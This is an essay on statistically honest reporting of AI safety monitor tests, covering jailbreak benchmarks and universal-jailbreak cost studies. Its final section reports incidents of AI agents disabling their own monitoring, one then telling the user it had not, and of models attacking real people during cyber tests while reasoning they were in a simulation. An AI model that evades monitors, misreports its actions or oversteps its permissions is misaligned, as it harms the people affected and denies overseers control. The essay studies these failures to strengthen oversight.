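Suppose a developer tests an AI monitor on 12 attack families, with 200 harmful transcripts from each. The monitor catches every transcript in 11 families and misses 24 in the twelfth. The developer could truthfully announce that the monitor catches 99% of attacks, since it missed 24 of 2,400.

Authentication engineers would report the same test quite differently. Whether an AI developer should copy one of their practices depends on whether the practice's assumptions hold for AI monitoring and how much time and money it takes.

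### Bounds that allow for clusters

The upper confidence bound is the easiest practice to adopt, because it takes one line of arithmetic. The bound assumes independent trials from the population the claim covers. By the Rule of 3, no misses in 200 independent transcripts would support a miss rate of at most 1.5% for each of the 11 clean families.

But the developer made each family's 200 transcripts from 20 scenarios, ten per scenario, so they aren't independent. Suppose the twelfth family's 24 misses fall in six scenarios, with 6, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 misses. The correlation within scenarios is then about r = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample is 54 transcripts, and the bound for a family with no misses rises to about 5.5%.

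That figure assumes that the other families cluster like the twelfth. If the monitor always caught either everything in a scenario or nothing, the 20 scenarios would count as 20 trials and the bound would be 14%. Publishing the number of scenarios takes no extra work and lets readers try other values of r. Getting the bound back down to 1.5% at r = 0.3 would require writing 74 scenarios per family instead of 20.

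If each of the 12 bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, independently of the others, there is a 46% chance that at least one is too low. For all 12 to hold together at 95% confidence, each needs about 99.6% confidence, which raises the bound for a clean family to about 10%.

Published tests don't always allow for sample size. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks. A model earns the top grade, "Excellent", if at most 0.1% of its answers break the benchmark's rules. On 264 plain prompts, that requires zero violations, and even then the upper bound on the model's true violation rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

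### The worst family

Reporting each family separately makes sense if attackers can choose their method. They can do this at least as easily against AI monitors as against fingerprint sensors, since rewriting a prompt is easier than casting a new fake finger. The developer's headline figure should therefore be the twelfth family's 12%, with an upper bound of about 22% after the same allowance for clustering.

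Sorting attacks into families is harder than sorting fake fingers by material, because attackers combine techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 techniques that combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. A developer could define the families so that one weakness is spread thinly across several of them. Maple and colleagues limit this freedom by using fixed rules to classify attacks by how they work. They also warn that a single success rate may describe only one of an attack's many configurations.

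The benchmark shows that testers can report which categories of attack work best without publishing the attacks themselves. But its results leave out one of its 12 attacks because the automated grader couldn't handle it. Leaving it out was reasonable, but an omitted attack could be the worst one, so a developer should list any omitted attack family as untested.

A limit for every family could start loose and tighten later. According to its revision history, the FIDO Alliance drafted a rule in January 2018 that required fakes to succeed less than 20% of the time for five of six easy species and three of four harder ones. For the other two species, the limit was 50%. The Alliance moved to a 7% limit in 2020.

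Neither practice covers families that nobody tested. In the example, one family in 12 had misses. If the 12 were a random sample, up to 34% of all families could have misses, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose families at random, so even 34% isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

### What an attack costs

An attacker who needs only one working method cares less about the miss rate than about how long it takes to find that method. Temoshok and colleagues apply a similar idea to authentication, defining stronger levels of login security as those that require an attacker to have better capabilities and more resources. Using testers to estimate that time for an AI monitor assumes that they are about as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

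Timm and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured this effort in dollars. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of their techniques on four models, along with 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons:

| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations that worked (of 500) | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
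|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

The figure reported for the last two models is the lowest cost consistent with finding nothing, which is based on the same reasoning as an upper bound on an error rate. Other developers could easily copy this practice.

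By the Rule of 3, the two zeros are consistent with up to 0.3% of random combinations working on either model, which would be more than 300,000 of the 100 million. The automated grader also missed 23.6% of successful attacks in a check against human labels. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a recorded 75%. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models. That seems right for the ranking, given the size of the gap, but an attack that worked on 90% of requests could have gone uncounted.

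They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so the lower bound doesn't apply to someone who uses them.

A single cost or number of hours doesn't show what happens after the first success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead plots the number of harmful requests each red-teamer fulfils against the time that person spends evading the safeguards. Suppose two monitors each take 30 hours to evade for the first time. The attacker then gets 50 answers in an hour past the first monitor, but needs another five hours for each further answer past the second. The second monitor is much better, but the difference appears only in the curve.

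Measuring effort is the most demanding practice so far because it takes many hours of skilled work that a script can't simply repeat. It is probably worth doing where one working attack could do great harm, but it is harder to justify for spam.

### Testing layers together and auditing live traffic

Joint testing requires running every layer on the same items at the thresholds used in deployment. This is easier in AI monitoring than in biometrics. A developer can replay the same 2,400 transcripts through any number of monitors, which mainly takes computing time, whereas a laboratory has to bring volunteers back.

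Suppose the monitor in the example is two monitors, either of which can block. The first misses 60 transcripts, the second misses 90, and 24 transcripts get past both. If their misses were independent, only about two would get past both. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would therefore estimate a joint miss rate about a tenth of the actual one.

Auditing unflagged traffic works only if reviewers can recognise harm and the monitor misses harmful conversations often enough for some to turn up in a sample. At two minutes each, 10,000 conversations take about 330 hours to read. Bounty participants spent roughly five times as long attacking Anthropic's production-grade classifiers. Reviewers would also read ordinary people's private conversations, so the developer needs strict rules about who can see them.

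Random sampling doesn't work for very rare events, such as the four break-ins that Anthropic looked for in its stored transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked the set containing the fourth break-in. A wider search then covered 481 million transcripts, about 98% of which Claude never reviewed.

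If Anthropic had read a random 10,000 of those unreviewed transcripts and found no incidents, up to about 140,000 could still have remained, at 95% confidence. A targeted search is better for finding a handful of incidents, while a random sample is better for estimating how many ordinary misses there are. A developer needs both, and shouldn't present a targeted search as a measurement of the miss rate.

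### A model report

With these practices, the announcement that the monitor catches 99% of attacks becomes something like this. The figures for false alarms, red-teaming and live traffic are also invented, and the bounds are at 95% confidence:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | Two monitors, either of which can block; versions and thresholds fixed before the test |
| False alarms | 40 of 20,000 harmless conversations (0.2%) |
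| Test set | 12 attack families, 20 scenarios per family, 10 transcripts per scenario |
| Worst family | 24 of 200 missed (12%); upper bound 22% |
| Each of the other 11 families | 0 of 200 missed; upper bound 5.5%, assuming r = 0.3 |
| Pooled miss rate | 1%, which depends on the mix of families |
| Misses by layer | First monitor 60, second monitor 90, both 24 |
| Untested families | No bound |
| Red-teaming | 2 new working attacks in 600 hours; compatible with one every 95 hours |
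| Audit of live traffic | 3 harmful conversations in 10,000 unflagged; estimated miss rate 13%, interval 3% to 30% |
| Applies until | Any change to the model, monitors or thresholds |

The audit figures come from the earlier example of a million conversations with 2,000 confirmed harmful flags. The audit's interval excludes 1%, so the pooled test result is a poor guide to live traffic. Real users may send more borderline requests than the test set contains, or more attacks like those in the twelfth family. Only the audit revealed this problem, and the developer could start investigating it by reading the three missed conversations.

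The table doesn't name the worst family, since the developer may want to fix the weakness first.

### Laboratories and certificates

A FIDO certificate is useful because an accredited laboratory tests a defined product (the "target of evaluation") and customers then get that product. An AI monitor runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it without customers noticing. An evaluator could record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any file does, for the model, monitors, prompts and thresholds. The evaluator could later check whether the live system still matches, but only with access to it.

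Several proposals would bring such outside checks to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four assurance levels, ranked by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, and auditors can query several versions of a model with its safety classifiers on or off. The paper describes this level as achievable now. An audit at the second level takes months or longer, and auditors also get samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews, records of past incidents and the ability to remove every safeguard. Even the lowest level would allow some testing of how safeguards work together.

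*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and a poor rating for any stage pulls down the overall rating. Reporting the worst family follows the same principle. Systems that the auditor didn't have enough access to evaluate get the lowest rating, so a developer gains nothing by withholding the weakest part.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and calls for mandatory government tests of AI safeguards, comparing them to the safety assessments nuclear reactors need before operating. One reason is that much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified, so private testers lack it. But the paper concedes that the best safeguards can change each year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

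Formal standards also take time. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, entered its enquiry stage in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.

The main danger of a certificate is that people will read too much into it. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on attacks that are already widely available. They say that meeting it doesn't guarantee a secure model, but that failing it shows the developer hasn't used defences that others already have.

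Developers may also train models specifically to pass the test. Maple and colleagues warn that a model can learn to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse even harmless requests written that way. This may explain why three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain harmful prompts. They keep their attacks secret, which makes such training harder. Adding harmless requests in the same style to the test would reveal it, because the model would refuse those too.

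*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also faults one developer's framework because it lists only "potential" tests of safeguards and doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to pass. One of those tests is whether monitors have a high recall rate, which could mean 90% or 99.9%.

An independent minimum standard for AI monitors, with named versions, listed attack families and numerical limits, seems worthwhile now, but none of these tests can justify certifying a monitor as secure.

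### Objections to the comparison

Whether someone is who they claim to be has a right answer, but people can disagree about what is harmful. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers judge the same 40 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer broke the rules, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave real help. One person then labelled the remaining 819 answers.

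This is a serious problem when measuring very low miss rates, but much less of one when distinguishing a family with a 12% miss rate from one with a 1% miss rate. The developer can also report the disagreement. For example, reviewers might split over three unflagged transcripts in one of the clean families. Its observed miss rate is then zero if those transcripts are harmless and about 1.5% if they are harmful, and the report should give both figures.

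Attackers can immediately copy a prompt that fools a monitor, whereas each thief has to make a fake finger to fool a fingerprint reader. A miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage after a discovery. But the developer can respond faster than a phone maker, because one update to a central monitor protects every user. The report should include both the time attackers took to find the weakness and the time from discovery to repair. A weakness that takes 300 hours to find and stays open for three months may do more harm than one that takes 30 hours to find and stays open for a day.

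Limits on attempts are also weaker for AI monitors. A phone can lock after five failures, but someone locked out of an AI account can open another or, as Timm and colleagues point out, try another company's model. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the developer closes an account after three failures, and a new account costs $20. An attacker would need about seven accounts on average, or $140. The limit raises the price of an attack but doesn't prevent it. Identity checks would raise the price further, but they would reduce privacy and convenience for honest users. A report that gives the chance of success per attempt should therefore also explain what it takes to get more attempts.

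Certificates last much longer than AI models. sec-certs' *TactiGuard PG* page lists a Common Criteria certificate for a detection product that runs from June 2026 to June 2031. Anthropic's Fable 5 was in the news in July 2026 and Fable 5.2 was out by November, so a five-year certificate would make little sense for either.

A developer can easily repeat the automated part of the model report by rerunning 2,400 transcripts overnight after every update. Red-teaming is harder to repeat, so the report should state which version the red team attacked. The developer also needs new test items from time to time, because a monitor trained on the old ones will do well on them even if it hasn't improved.

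The hardest objection to answer is that one severe miss may matter more than any rate. Four break-ins among 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but they were still worth disclosing. Payment regulators can weight fraud by its value in euros, but there is no agreed way to weigh a phishing email against help with a biological weapon. Reporting results separately for each kind of harm avoids that comparison. For the worst kinds, though, no feasible test can show that misses are rare enough, so much of the protection has to come from other measures, such as restricting who can use the model and what it can do.

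### When the model knows about the monitor

A silicone finger used to fool a fingerprint reader works the same way in a laboratory as in a thief's hand, and a harmful message is the same whether a tester or an attacker types it. But some monitors watch for harmful actions by the AI model itself, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal state concluded that it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour.

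Without such an estimate, a cautious reader could discard every test the model recognised. If 1,000 independent audits found no harmful behaviour and the model recognised 43% of them as tests, 570 would remain, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour would rise from 0.3% to 0.53%. This modest correction works only if the remaining tests are typical. A model may most easily recognise the most dramatic scenarios, which matter most. Running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test would give a better estimate.

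A July 2026 incident shows a different difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) explains in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that models took unsanctioned actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of 43 Claude Mythos 5 runs, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

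Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

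A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may let a bad action through because it accepts the model's justification that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this could make monitoring harder, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. The same advice applies to test sets for monitors. A developer who removes transcripts of bad behaviour because the model "thought it was a test" may remove the ones that are hardest for the monitor to catch.

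Better behaviour in later tests is ambiguous for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. AISI also notes that its methods might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. If the model is never that confident during a test, a clean result puts no bound on what it would do when it is.

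A model can also interfere with the monitor itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then told the user it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, but that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence.

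Whatever the motive, a monitor catches nothing while it is off. If m is its miss rate when running and u is the share of harmful tasks that run without it, then

Overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

With m = 1% and u = 2%, the overall rate is about 3%. A laboratory test of a fixed configuration measures only m. To find unmonitored tasks, the developer has to compare a list of every task started with a list of every task monitored, and keep both lists where agents can't edit them. An agent's assurance isn't enough, as the second case shows.

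Even a small gap in coverage can let many harmful tasks escape the monitor. Suppose 1,000 of a million tasks run without the monitor, and 1,000 of the million are harmful. If agents switch off monitoring for reasons unrelated to harm, about one harmful task goes unmonitored, but if they do it in order to misbehave, all 1,000 could. The developer can find out how many harmful tasks escaped by reviewing the 1,000 unmonitored ones, as long as some other record of the agents' actions survives.
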